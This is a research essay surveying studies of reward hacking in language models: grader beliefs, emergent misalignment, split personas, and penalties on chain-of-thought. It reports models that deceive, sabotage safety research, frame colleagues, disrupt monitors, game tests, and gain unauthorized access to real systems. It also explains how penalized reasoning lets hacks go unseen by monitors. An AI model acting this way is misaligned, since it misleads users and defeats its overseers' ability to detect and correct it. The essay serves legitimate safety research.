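The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The 87 percent was close to its rate before the finetuning, which suggests that the model had already been acting as if finishing was what counted. In the other condition, it kept its promise in 91 percent of cases, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership cared more about finishing. Those runs alone would have made the model look honest. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern on Log Falsification, where the gap between the two conditions was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

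In one run the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, and considered whether the task was testing for this. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model stopped, and made the promise while planning to break it. "This is explicit deception," it wrote. The model stated what its developer wanted and gave the expected score as its reason for the deception. The comparison between the two copies supports that reason, because changing the belief about the grader changed how often the model broke its promise. Hardly any other written admission has such experimental support, although the experiment shows the belief's influence across many runs, not in this particular one.

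The experiment has a weakness that the coding styles avoid, because its documents described dilemmas much like the one in the evaluation. The model may therefore have learned something closer to a set of instructions than a general belief. In both conditions, the model broke promises much less often at the early checkpoint than it had originally, probably because so many documents about honesty made honesty more salient.

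These results are also relevant to the two interpretations of o3's improvement on Log Falsification. A late checkpoint that would stop falsifying logs if it believed the grader rewarded honesty could appear honest after safety training even if what it cares about hadn't changed. The researchers tested only o3 checkpoints from before safety training, so they did not find out whether this happened. Running the same test on the released model would check this directly. If o3 now reports honestly for good reasons, teaching it that the grader rewards false logs should make little difference.

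### Seeking reward without hacking, and hacking without seeking it

Reward-seeking and reward hacking are easy to confuse because the same model often shows both. Reward hacking is a behavior and reward-seeking is a motive, and a model can show either one without the other.

The boat agent hacked its reward without any beliefs about a grader, and a language model that skips difficult tests out of fixed habit does not act on such beliefs either. Conversely, a reward-seeker that believes the grader wants honest work will do honest work. o3's training seems to have produced reward-seeking without much hacking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that, as far as they could observe, successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low while the grader gap grew.

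Metagaming is also distinct from reward seeking. A model can reason about a grader and then ignore the grader's preferences. If the prompt describes the grader, a model can also seek reward without metagaming, because the grader is then part of the task.

Even so, training a model to hack seems to make it more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original GPT-OSS to 86 in the version trained to hack. In Kimi, it rose only from 2 to 15. This matches Redwood's independent impression that the training had affected GPT-OSS more strongly.

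The documents never mentioned the exploits that these models had learned, and using a comprehension is not an exploit. Memorized tricks would therefore not explain why the GPT-OSS hacker changed its coding style to suit the grader. It had apparently learned to give the grader's preferences more weight in general, at least in programming. Kimi's smaller change could mean that the Kimi hacker relies more on particular tricks, or that documents about OpenAI's grader had less effect on a model from another company.

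Whether a model skips tests out of habit or to earn reward affects what a developer can do about it. Training removes the habit if it penalizes skipped tests consistently enough. A reward-seeker can respond to the same penalty by updating its belief about what the grader accepts, and it will then score as well as a model that shares the developer's aims. Further training can't separate those two models until the grader makes a mistake.

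### Where the task ends

The definition of metagaming depends on separating the task as described from everything outside it, but few prompts make clear where the task ends. Two people might send a model the same programming problem. One just wants working code and would find talk of grading strange, while the other plans to run tests and would expect any careful programmer to think about what they might cover. Since the prompt is the same, whether the model's reasoning about tests counts as metagaming depends on something only the sender knows. If the model tries to work out what the sender had in mind, it is already reasoning about things outside the task.

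One of OpenAI's own examples illustrates the difficulty. A question showed the late checkpoint a piece of text and asked whether the text was part of a process developers use to oversee the model's behavior. The checkpoint reasoned at length about where the question might have come from, and answered incorrectly. But the question itself invited reasoning about oversight, so it is hard to say what a model that considered only the task would have done.

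Schoen agrees that the concept is loose and needs a better definition, but maintains that it describes something real. In the clear cases, a model given an ordinary task decides not to cheat because of a monitor that wasn't mentioned in the task. Schoen offered the oversight question to show how tangled the reasoning can become, not as a typical case or as misconduct. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had also written that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

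The vague boundary affects some results more than others. A figure such as 62.1 percent is hard to interpret on its own, because a monitor that drew the boundary elsewhere would have produced a different number. A rise between two checkpoints is more reliable, since the same monitor judged the same tasks both times. The grader gap does not depend on the boundary, because it comes from counting comprehensions and broken promises, not from deciding which thoughts belonged to the task.

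### Habit or pursuit

Another objection is that much of the bad behavior people notice in current models looks like fixed habit, not the pursuit of a grader's approval. Many models have verbal tics that some grader probably once rewarded. A user can explain that a tic is annoying, and the model can agree, say why, and then repeat it in the next paragraph. A model that was trying to please someone would have stopped once it had evidence that the tic was unwelcome. The everyday usefulness of models also suggests that they aren't pursuing a grader's approval. An agent that treated every request as a graded exam would waste much of its effort looking for answer keys that do not exist, and most users see nothing like that.

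Schoen replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, as the experiments with opposite beliefs show, and that people also encounter reward hacking fairly regularly in ordinary coding work. The first point is hard to dispute for the cases tested, because a fixed habit would not reverse when the documents did. But people who emphasize habit can accept this point, since a model might pursue the grader's approval when a task looks like a training exercise and rely on habits and ordinary helpfulness when it doesn't. Højmark and colleagues tested mostly short programming problems, so their results are compatible with this possibility.

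The disagreement is largely about how much of the hacking that users encounter comes from each source, and the coding-style experiments cannot measure that. They show that beliefs about the grader can change how a model writes a list, but the same model's exploits might still be automatic.

The method could also test an exploit directly. Researchers could teach one copy of a hacking model that graders now detect the always-equal object and give it no credit, and teach another copy that graders accept it. Both sets of documents would say that users dislike it. If only the second copy kept using the object, a belief about the grader would be driving the exploit, whereas if both kept using it, the exploit would be a habit. Researchers could also give each copy the same problems twice, once with a visible score and once as a casual request from a colleague, to see whether the result depends on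 how much the task looks like an exam.

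## Whether knowing exploitation shows a bad character

A student who knowingly cheats on an exam may be dishonest in most things, may care only about the grade, or may have picked up the habit at a school where everyone cheated. Researchers have offered similar explanations for language models that exploit their tests. All of them predict exploits on graded coding tasks, so the evidence that helps distinguish them comes from what the model does in other situations.

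### Where the explanations disagree

A model might exploit tests because it has a generally bad persona. A persona is a character-like pattern of traits that a language model can express across many situations. If a bad persona is the cause, we would expect the model to also give harmful advice, lie about its goals or sabotage people's work, even in conversations where nothing is scored.

The model might instead have a drive to score well on the current task. It would then likely exploit any measure it noticed, including measures unlike those in its training, and search for the grader when the grader wasn't obvious. When it found no measure to score on, it would likely behave like any other assistant.

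The model might instead have learned habits that only certain contexts trigger. If so, it should hack in tasks that resemble its training environments, whether or not anyone grades them, and miss easy exploits in tasks that look different.

Only a bad persona should lead a model to give harmful advice about a difficult marriage. In an unfamiliar game with a visible score, a drive to score should lead the model to use exploits, but coding habits should not.

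### How cheating could produce a bad persona

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior. Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, described its discovery in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team fine-tuned a GPT model on code with undisclosed security holes. The resulting model was deceptive, gave malicious advice on other subjects and, in one example, praised the Nazis.

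Evans does not claim to have a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviors. His best guess is that a chat model may fit the training examples more easily by making the assistant character it plays bad in general. An assistant that slips security holes into Python code but is otherwise honest and kind would have a strange personality that pretraining text hardly contains. When OpenAI replicated the study, its model sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Evans's team has also found internal representations of traits such as maliciousness, which researchers can turn up or down.

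The insecure-code model was not reward hacking, because it imitated examples and nobody scored its programs. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* studies something closer to reward hacking. It fine-tuned a model on examples of harmless reward hacks, and the model then tried to hack chess games 94 percent of the time. The tests also gave the model chances to choose a more generous human grader and to rewrite its own reward function. These results show that a tendency to exploit can spread to new tasks, but a drive to score and a bad persona would explain that equally well.

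The strongest evidence for a bad persona comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), which covers models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the procedure. The Anthropic researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it about several exploits, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the model on invented documents about them. One exploit was the always-equal object, another ended the program before the tests could run, and a third rewrote the test report to record a pass. They then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where these exploits worked.

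The model learned to hack and did badly on all the misalignment tests the researchers gave it, for example by cooperating with malicious actors. When a user asked about its goals, Evans says, the model reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible but that humans would not be happy with this. It then answered that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on a real safety research codebase, it tried to sabotage the research.

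Coding habits would not make a model cooperate with malicious actors, and cooperating would not obviously raise its score. The model's answer about its goals is more ambiguous. A model that wanted only a high score might have the same private goal and tell the same lie, because graders usually reward reassuring answers.

### Why permission might matter

Three measures worked against the misalignment in Anthropic's experiment: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that an exploit is permitted, so that learning it does not imply disobedience. The model can then learn the same exploits for the same reward, yet it behaves better. This suggests that the damage comes from what the exploit implies about the assistant rather than from the exploit itself.

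A calculation with invented numbers shows how permission could have this effect. Suppose that before training, the model assigns a 99 percent probability to playing a helpful assistant and 1 percent to playing a bad one. The instructions forbid an exploit, which the helpful assistant would use in 1 percent of attempts and the bad one in 50 percent. By Bayes' theorem, one exploit multiplies the odds of the bad assistant by 50, so its probability rises from 1 percent to 34 percent. If the instructions permit the exploit, the helpful assistant might use it in 50 percent of attempts too, and one exploit would then leave the probability of the bad assistant at 1 percent.

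Evans describes training as finding a probable personality that matches the behavior, which is similar to applying Bayes' theorem, though training does not do so literally. The calculation also suggests why results might change over time. If pretraining text comes to include many coding agents that game their tests but are otherwise harmless, a third character, one that isn't bad in general, could also explain an exploit. Some researchers suspect this has already happened to recent models.

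However, permission may need to be given alongside the exploit. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents to teach it in advance that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior. One document presented OpenAI's boat as the start of a history in which safety researchers learned to love exploits. The model then practiced on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and its system prompt contained hints about the exploits. The documents did not protect it against emergent misalignment. Perhaps the model had learned to repeat that hacking was acceptable without applying this to its own hacking.

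Inoculation prompting may also leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Evans's team tried prompts that gave an innocent explanation for bad behavior in the training data. The models seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but their misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned it.

### A reproduction with mixed results

Anthropic's environments and model weights are private, so Golechha and colleagues at AISI tried to reproduce the result with open ones. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS and planted the same three exploits in competition programming problems. They chose problems hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them, so honest attempts would usually fail.

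In the version with prompts, the researchers described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway under most training settings. In the version with documents, the researchers trained the models on about 70,000 documents and left the exploits out of the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The resulting misalignment was much less consistent than the hacking. These are some of the worst runs:

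| Model and source of knowledge | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Misaligned answers about alignment | Misaligned answers to Evans's team's questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 18% | 1% | 3% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 27% | 7% | 3% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4% | 18% | 1% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
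| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The overall figures match an average over six tests in which the two tests not shown contributed almost nothing. Framing a colleague therefore accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the worst run. That is a serious failing and has nothing to do with passing code tests. But a generally bad persona should also have affected the answers to the direct questions, and at least 92 percent of those were acceptable in these runs.

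Golechha and colleagues also gave some models the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled. The Olmo 7B model still drifted slightly toward misalignment, which makes its high figures harder to attribute to hacking. Training on documents about reward hacking made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B significantly more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had reported no such effect. Some of the bad behavior may therefore come from those documents rather than from the hacking itself.

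Scoring may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues corrected the tests, which had counted gibberish, confusion and academic discussion as misalignment. Weaker models probably produce more of all three.

### Training on exploits without describing them first

The experiment in which GPT-OSS-120b wrote "let's cheat" removed the descriptions altogether, so GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 had to discover the exploits themselves. The researchers made the tasks diverse to keep a model from memorizing one trick, but GPT-OSS sometimes found one that worked across tasks anyway. In one set of tasks, it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

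The tendency to hack spread to some new tasks. In one, a model was supposed to speed up a calculation and could cheat by using more processors than it was allowed. It became steadily more likely to cheat as training went on. It also found a way to cheat that the researchers hadn't expected, by doing the long calculations before the timer started.

The models did not develop a bad character along with the hacking. Both scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, and these results were similar before and after training. The researchers also found nothing alarming in personality tests or long conversations with the models.

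The researchers then tried to create a bad character. Partway through training, they added a prompt that said reward hacking was terrible and evil and that the model must never do it. This reverses inoculation prompting. If exploits do harm because of what they imply about the assistant, learning to hack in defiance of such a prompt should do more harm. The hack rate fell briefly and then recovered, but the misalignment scores hardly changed. The models never mentioned the prompt in their reasoning, even when its wording was very forceful.

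This counts against the persona explanation, though less than it might seem to. The models had already learned to hack before the prompt appeared, and they may have learned to ignore it, in which case it couldn't change what the exploit meant to them. Golechha and colleagues used prompts that prohibited the exploits from the start of training, and they did find some misalignment. Using the reverse prompt from the start of training would be a better comparison.

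The researchers conclude that their models learned a set of exploits but only a weak drive to use them. The models hacked on tasks that resembled their training but often missed easy opportunities on others, whereas a strong drive to score should have helped them on any task with a score to game. In a maze task, for example, a model could have searched the file system for the program that computed its reward. It exploited what it found when it searched, but it rarely searched.

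A model that aims for a high score but is bad at finding exploits might behave the same way. The models sometimes misunderstood what a task would reward, and a slight length penalty during training may have discouraged them from exploring. The researchers accept that their training may have been too weak or too short, and they regard their result as almost no evidence that future models will be safe from this path to misalignment.

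### Why the experiments came out differently

GPT-OSS and Kimi can develop emergent misalignment, since both became broadly misaligned when the same researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples, as Evans's team had done. They may still respond differently to reinforcement learning than to this fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning rewards text they produced themselves.

Another possibility is that models need to hear about reward hacking before they practice it. Documents or prompts could lead a model to group many different tricks together as "reward hacking" and associate it with villains. A model that discovers the tricks separately might see each as an ordinary programming technique. Documents aren't necessary, since Anthropic and AISI also produced misalignment with prompts instead, but those prompts described the exploits too and could have had the same effect.

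Task diversity might matter as well. A model that uses the same trick on every problem could come to represent itself as a cheat, while a model that needs a different trick each time might learn only the tricks. The researchers say they thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and they doubt that their tasks were more diverse than Anthropic's.

Another possible reason a Claude model generalized so badly in 2025 is that Claude models have more consistent personas than other models. If the character that writes code is closely related to the one that gives advice, corrupting the first will affect the second. This would mean that a consistent persona, usually regarded as a safety advantage, also has a drawback.

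Published results may also exaggerate how easily hacking leads to a bad persona, if researchers mainly publish the experiments that succeed in producing one. Some researchers say informally that several attempts to produce emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to teach models to hack failed and were not published, though outsiders can't check how well those attempts were designed.

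### A Claude model that pursued the score

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes training an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and diverse set of real reward hacks. The resulting model, which Anthropic calls Hacker-Opus, took whatever actions it believed would earn a high reward on the current task, including actions that were harmful, deceptive, or clearly against the wishes of users or developers.

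Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no obvious reward or grader, or when the action that would score was also what a well-behaved model would do. Anthropic found no sign of classic emergent misalignment or of plans to gain reward beyond the current task. The model also did not cover for itself when it served as a monitor for reward hacking. A drive to score fits these findings much better than a bad persona does.

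They also make the consistency of Claude's personas a less convincing explanation for the earlier result, since Hacker-Opus is a Claude model too. The diversity of its training hacks may be why it escaped emergent misalignment. But Anthropic had also changed the underlying model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity.

Hacker-Opus showed significantly more awareness of graders and evaluations, so it may have behaved well on some character tests because it expected graders to reward kindness. GPT-OSS's near-zero scores may have the same explanation, since the experiments with opposite beliefs showed that its training had also made it more responsive to graders' preferences. To rule this out, researchers would need situations in which bad behavior is tempting and the model sees no sign of a test.

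Hacker-Opus also seemed unaware of its tendency to hack, whereas models with a bad persona can often describe it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models of three sizes on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They then measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on wrong trivia answers averaged 0.71 for harmfulness and rated themselves 0.62, while the original models averaged 0.07 and rated themselves close to zero.

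Self-ratings are not a reliable test, though. After Vaugrante and colleagues retrained the smaller models on correct answers, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell, but their answers remained fairly harmful. Hacker-Opus might also appear unaware because denying hacking scores well, or because the training changed its behavior in graded tasks without affecting how it describes itself.

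OpenAI ran two of Anthropic's misalignment tests, including the questions from Evans's team, on o3's late checkpoints and found no misaligned answers or reasoning. These checkpoints' reasoning had also shown no villainous persona. But o3 rarely hacked successfully during that part of training, so the result does not directly test whether hacking makes a model misaligned.

### Different personas for different tasks

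Evans described to Qureshi an experiment in which his team trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included a harmful ingredient. When a user asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the user asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Stealing cargo has little to do with cooking, so the model had learned more than a habit of writing poisonous recipes, but it still behaved well when the sea wasn't mentioned.

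A recent proposal called split personas applies this idea to reward hacking. The proposal holds that when an exploit earns reward, the model learns that hacking is acceptable in general and also that it is acceptable in tasks like this one. Training on other tasks cancels most of the general lesson but only part of the narrower one. The model then adopts whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in the current context. A persona here includes values and also beliefs, such as the belief that the surroundings are simulated.

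A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let the model's tendency to hack be g + c in coding tasks and g in ordinary conversation, where g and c both start at 0. Each rewarded exploit adds 1 to both g and c, so after ten exploits the tendency is 20 in coding and 10 in conversation. Suppose each correction during conversation subtracts 1 from g. Ten corrections bring the tendency in conversation back to 0, but in coding it is still 10. Developers who test the model only in conversation would conclude that they had solved the problem.

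If this is right, extra alignment training may never make a model robustly aligned while developers also train it on tasks that reward misbehavior. The proposal includes no new experiments, and its author considers it likely but far from proven. It does explain the common informal observation that a cheating model often answers honestly when someone interrupts it to ask whether it is doing what it should be doing. Nothing in a hackable training task resembles that question, so the question may bring out the persona that developers trained to be honest. That could also be why o3 condemned its own plan when METR asked about it. But a persona trained to admit misdeeds might sometimes confess to things it hadn't done.

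Split personas and a drive to score would explain most behavior in coding tasks about equally well. In one proposed test to distinguish them, researchers would train a grader-aware model to use very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe, then ask it what the grader wants. A model that pursues the grader's preferences should be able to say that the grader wants simple language when a giraffe is mentioned. If the model reliably uses simple language but doesn't connect this to a grader, it has probably learned only to respond that way to mentions of giraffes.

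Bad behavior is not necessarily safer for being confined to certain contexts. Anthropic's risk report treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which training or evaluation would likely reveal, from misalignment that depends on conditions narrow enough for them to miss. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the narrow condition could be one where the model has a lot to gain or is confident that nobody is testing it. A model with a good character in every other situation could still do great harm in that one.

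### How models argue that the exploit is wanted

A model with a bad persona might just write that it is about to cheat, as GPT-OSS did. But models often reason their way to the conclusion that an exploit is fine. Schoen noticed that late checkpoints of o3 used elaborate reasoning to find some interpretation under which the developers wanted a misaligned action. He compares this to a model writing its own inoculation prompt.

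Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. In one, after publishing a software package, a Claude model decided that it was still in a simulation because it did not recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates for its connections. Those authorities were genuine. When automated scanners began to install the package, Claude took them for scripted actors and never reconsidered.

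Training could produce such reasoning without any intention to deceive. A model with a good persona will rarely write that it is about to do something bad, so training has few attempts of that kind to strengthen. It will more often write that the user probably wants the tests to pass, or that nothing in a simulation can be harmed. If an exploit follows and earns reward, training strengthens the excuse along with it. The most useful excuses work for many exploits, and "this is only a simulation" is one of them. Developers' training environments are usually simulated, so a model never earns reward there by concluding that it has reached the real internet and should stop.

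Stronger training in good character might make this worse because, unlike a model with no objection to cheating, a model that is supposed to be honest needs an excuse that reconciles the exploit with its honesty. Evans's work on biased answers offers a possible parallel. Claude gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst when a user mentioned investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. In related tests, Claude several times described itself as neutral while giving biased answers, whereas the open model Qwen stated which goal it was following.

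Sincere excuses could also protect a model's character. If the model believes that the developers want the exploit, using it does not imply disobedience, just as with inoculation prompting. This might be why o3 showed no villainous persona. But a model that believes its excuses can do serious damage while regarding itself as well behaved. Such excuses are also not always necessary, since GPT-OSS admitted to cheating and still scored about zero on the misalignment tests.

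### From an admission to a character

In the invented calculation about permission, a forbidden exploit was evidence of a bad assistant because a helpful one would rarely use it. An exploit that the model labels as cheating should be stronger evidence, because the label rules out an innocent misunderstanding. If the persona explanation is right, models that label their exploits as cheating should behave worse elsewhere than models that don't mention their exploits or that justify them.

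Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model often hacked while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Models trained without the penalty reasoned openly about the hack and showed more emergent misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model that hacks without reasoning about it may have memorized the exploit, which would change its character less.

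But the penalty also limits every other change in the model, including changes to its character, so it could reduce misalignment regardless of what the model writes. Misalignment was also not always lower with the penalty. When the knowledge came from the prompt, Olmo 7B had an overall misalignment rate of 4.0 percent without the penalty and 4.3 percent with it.

Because of a misconfiguration in the same study, the researchers trained some models on the documents and also described the exploits in the prompt. All four models learned to hack. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hacks in its reasoning, and its misalignment score fell significantly below its original level. Olmo 32B hacked without mentioning it, and its score rose. The models differ in many other ways, and a search for hacking-related words counts neutral mentions as well as admissions. Still, anyone who judged these two models' characters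 by whether their reasoning mentioned the hacks would have ranked them in the wrong order.

An admission alone is therefore weak evidence about a model's character. GPT-OSS could recognize an exploit as cheating, decide to use it and remain harmless in conversation, and the Olmo models show that a model that cheats without saying so can also be willing to frame a colleague. A fairer test would train two copies of one model on the same exploits, one only on successful attempts that include an admission and the other only on successful attempts that include an excuse. If the copy that admitted to cheating did worse on the misalignment tests, its admissions would be evidence of a wider change.

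| Result | Generally bad persona | Drive to score on the task | Habits tied to contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 model sabotaged research and helped malicious actors | Strong support | Explains the lie about its goals, but not the rest | Evidence against |
| Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment | Support | Little bearing | Fits if the misalignment returns in contexts like those in training |
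| Golechha and colleagues found consistent hacking but misalignment mainly on one or two tests | Weak support | Does not explain framing a colleague | Does not explain framing a colleague |
| GPT-OSS and Kimi hacked without broad misalignment and missed easy exploits | Evidence against | Evidence against a strong drive | Support |
| Hacker-Opus pursued reward and otherwise appeared aligned | Evidence against | Strong support | Fits only if any graded task counts as the context |
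| o3's late checkpoints showed no villainous persona | Weak evidence against, since o3 rarely hacked | Support, because its behavior followed beliefs about the grader | Little bearing |
| The model trained on seafood recipes misbehaved only when prompts mentioned the sea | Fits a bad persona that appears only in some contexts | Little bearing | Supports the role of context, but the behavior was broader than a habit |
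| Models argued that an exploit was wanted or harmless | Evidence against an openly bad persona | Fits | Fits, especially with split personas |

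## What happens when the reasoning itself is penalized

A developer who finds "this is cheating, but it will pass" in a model's reasoning may want to train the model not to cheat. One obvious way is to have a monitor read every chain of thought during training and lower the reward whenever it finds talk of cheating. The model can then avoid the penalty either by giving up the exploit or by no longer mentioning it.

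### Two ways to avoid the penalty

Suppose a program that passes the tests earns a reward of 1 and one that fails earns 0. The developer subtracts 0.9 if the monitor finds an admission. On one hard problem, honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time, while an exploit always passes.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the tests and says so | 1 | 0.1 |
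| Exploits the tests and doesn't mention it | 1 | 1 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the penalty, a model that mentions its exploit in its reasoning earns less than one that does the work honestly. But a model can avoid the 0.9 penalty either by no longer exploiting the tests or by no longer mentioning the exploit. An unmentioned exploit earns the most because it still passes the tests.

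Training can only strengthen behavior the model already tries. Suppose the model hacks in 20 percent of its runs and says so in 90 percent of those. Then 18 percent of runs are open hacks, 2 percent are silent hacks and 80 percent are honest. With the penalty, the average reward is 0.198. Open hacks earn about 0.1 less than that, honest attempts earn almost exactly that, and silent hacks earn 0.8 more. Training therefore reinforces silent hacks by far the most per attempt, even though they are the rarest behavior. On an easy problem where honest attempts always pass, they would earn as much as silent hacks, and the penalty would do less damage.

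METR cites a March 2025 finding by OpenAI that, under a strong penalty for revealing the intent to hack in its reasoning, a model stopped revealing that intent but kept hacking. This is called obfuscated reward hacking. METR expects such a penalty to discourage hacking somewhat, but also to reward hacks that are too subtle for the monitor to catch. It warns that, at worst, the model could learn to leave out all its misaligned reasoning, including reasoning unrelated to exploits. METR therefore thinks it is good that the hacking it saw was so blatant. If blatant hacking disappeared, METR would want to check more carefully before concluding that the problem was solved.

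Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model announced in September 2026. During this run, which trained on the model's reasoning, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while hacking-related terms became 61 percent less common. The share of hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

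If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. A developer who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have recorded a modest improvement, although silent hacks had roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

### How much silence reassures

This example uses invented numbers to show how penalizing the reasoning affects a monitor. Before the penalty, a model hacks in 20 percent of its runs, and its written reasoning contains an admission in 90 percent of those. After the penalty, it hacks in 15 percent of its runs, and its reasoning contains an admission in 5 percent of those. The example assumes 10,000 runs before the penalty and 10,000 after, and that honest runs never contain an admission.

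| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks with an admission | 1,800 | 75 |
| Silent hacks | 200 | 1,425 |
| Honest runs | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Chance that a silent run is a hack | 200 / 8,200 = 2.4% | 1,425 / 9,925 = 14.4% |

The penalty has reduced hacking by a quarter, but a run without an admission is now about six times as likely to be a hack as it was before. Seeing no admission used to lower the estimated odds of a hack by 90 percent, and now lowers them by only 5 percent.

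Whether the penalty helps depends on how the developer uses the admissions. If nobody reads them, the penalty prevents 500 hacks without removing any information the developer was using. If the developer throws out every program that comes with an admission, the penalty increases the number of hacks that get through from 200 to 1,425. With the model admitting to only 5 percent of its hacks, the hacking rate would have to fall to about 2 percent for no more hacks to get through than before the penalty.

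The developer also can't tell from the written reasoning which of these things has happened. After the penalty, there are 75 admissions in 10,000 runs. These could come from the 1,500 hacks in the table, or from a model that hacked in only 83 runs and still admitted to 90 percent of its hacks, which would be a great success. To tell these cases apart, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes, such as a program's record of when the model uses planted exploits.

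The ambiguity resembles the one in o3's metagaming, which almost disappeared from one evaluation after safety training. A missing admission doesn't prove that someone penalized admissions, as Kimi K2.5's silent hacks showed. But a penalty makes intent harder to study. A reader who could once separate some of the hacks that the model recognized as cheating from those it may have considered legitimate can now find the same innocuous text with both.

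### When training should damage the reasoning

Experiments on this have given inconsistent results. In some, models learned to hide their reasoning, while in others the reasoning stayed legible despite the pressure. A framework from 2026 tries to predict the outcome before any training by splitting the reward into two parts:

total reward = reward for the output + reward for the text of the reasoning

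The reward for the output depends on whether the answer is good, so it shapes the computation that produces the answer, while the reward for the written reasoning depends only on its words. The two rewards conflict when no reasoning that scores well could also describe the computation the output needs. This happens when a model is penalized for writing about cheating but can pass its tests with an exploit, because the highest-scoring output requires a plan to exploit the tests and the highest-scoring reasoning leaves that plan out.

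Many rewards for a model's written reasoning don't conflict with its reward for the task. If a developer rewarded a model for reasoning in capital letters, it could still write in capitals that it was going to hack the tests. Some rewards may make the reasoning more informative. When a grader rewards sound steps in a proof, the model has to work through those steps to write them, and it then gets more answers right.

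The researchers tested the framework on two tasks, one in which a model inserted a backdoor into code and one in which it kept track of a series of coin flips. They used reinforcement learning and a variant that gives the model its rewards in the prompt without changing its weights. Monitors could no longer read the relevant reasoning when the two rewards conflicted, but they still could when the rewards didn't conflict. The conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on, because models tend strongly to write out the critical steps of a difficult problem. Some earlier experiments may have found no damage because their training pressure was too weak to overcome this tendency, but training on a far larger scale might overcome it.

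The framework assumes that the reasoning is transparent to begin with and that the important computation takes place in the text. The second assumption may not hold for an exploit as simple as the always-equal object, so the model should be able to leave out the explanation and still carry out the exploit almost as well. If so, a penalty would make the model stop mentioning the crudest exploits first, while it kept writing about those that need planning.

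The outcome depends on the tests as much as on the penalty. If the developer fixes the tests so that the exploit fails, the model gets the highest reward for both its reasoning and its output by planning to solve the problem honestly. The penalty on talk of cheating then no longer conflicts with the reward for the output.

### Graders that had access by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the graders in its reinforcement learning could see the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. It found these cases by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect the mistake automatically. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence that the mistake did little harm. Redwood saw an early draft of OpenAI's account, and OpenAI changed it in response to the most important criticisms.

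OpenAI mainly argued that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell from the available record what a model is doing, had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

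OpenAI's monitorability score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor clears)

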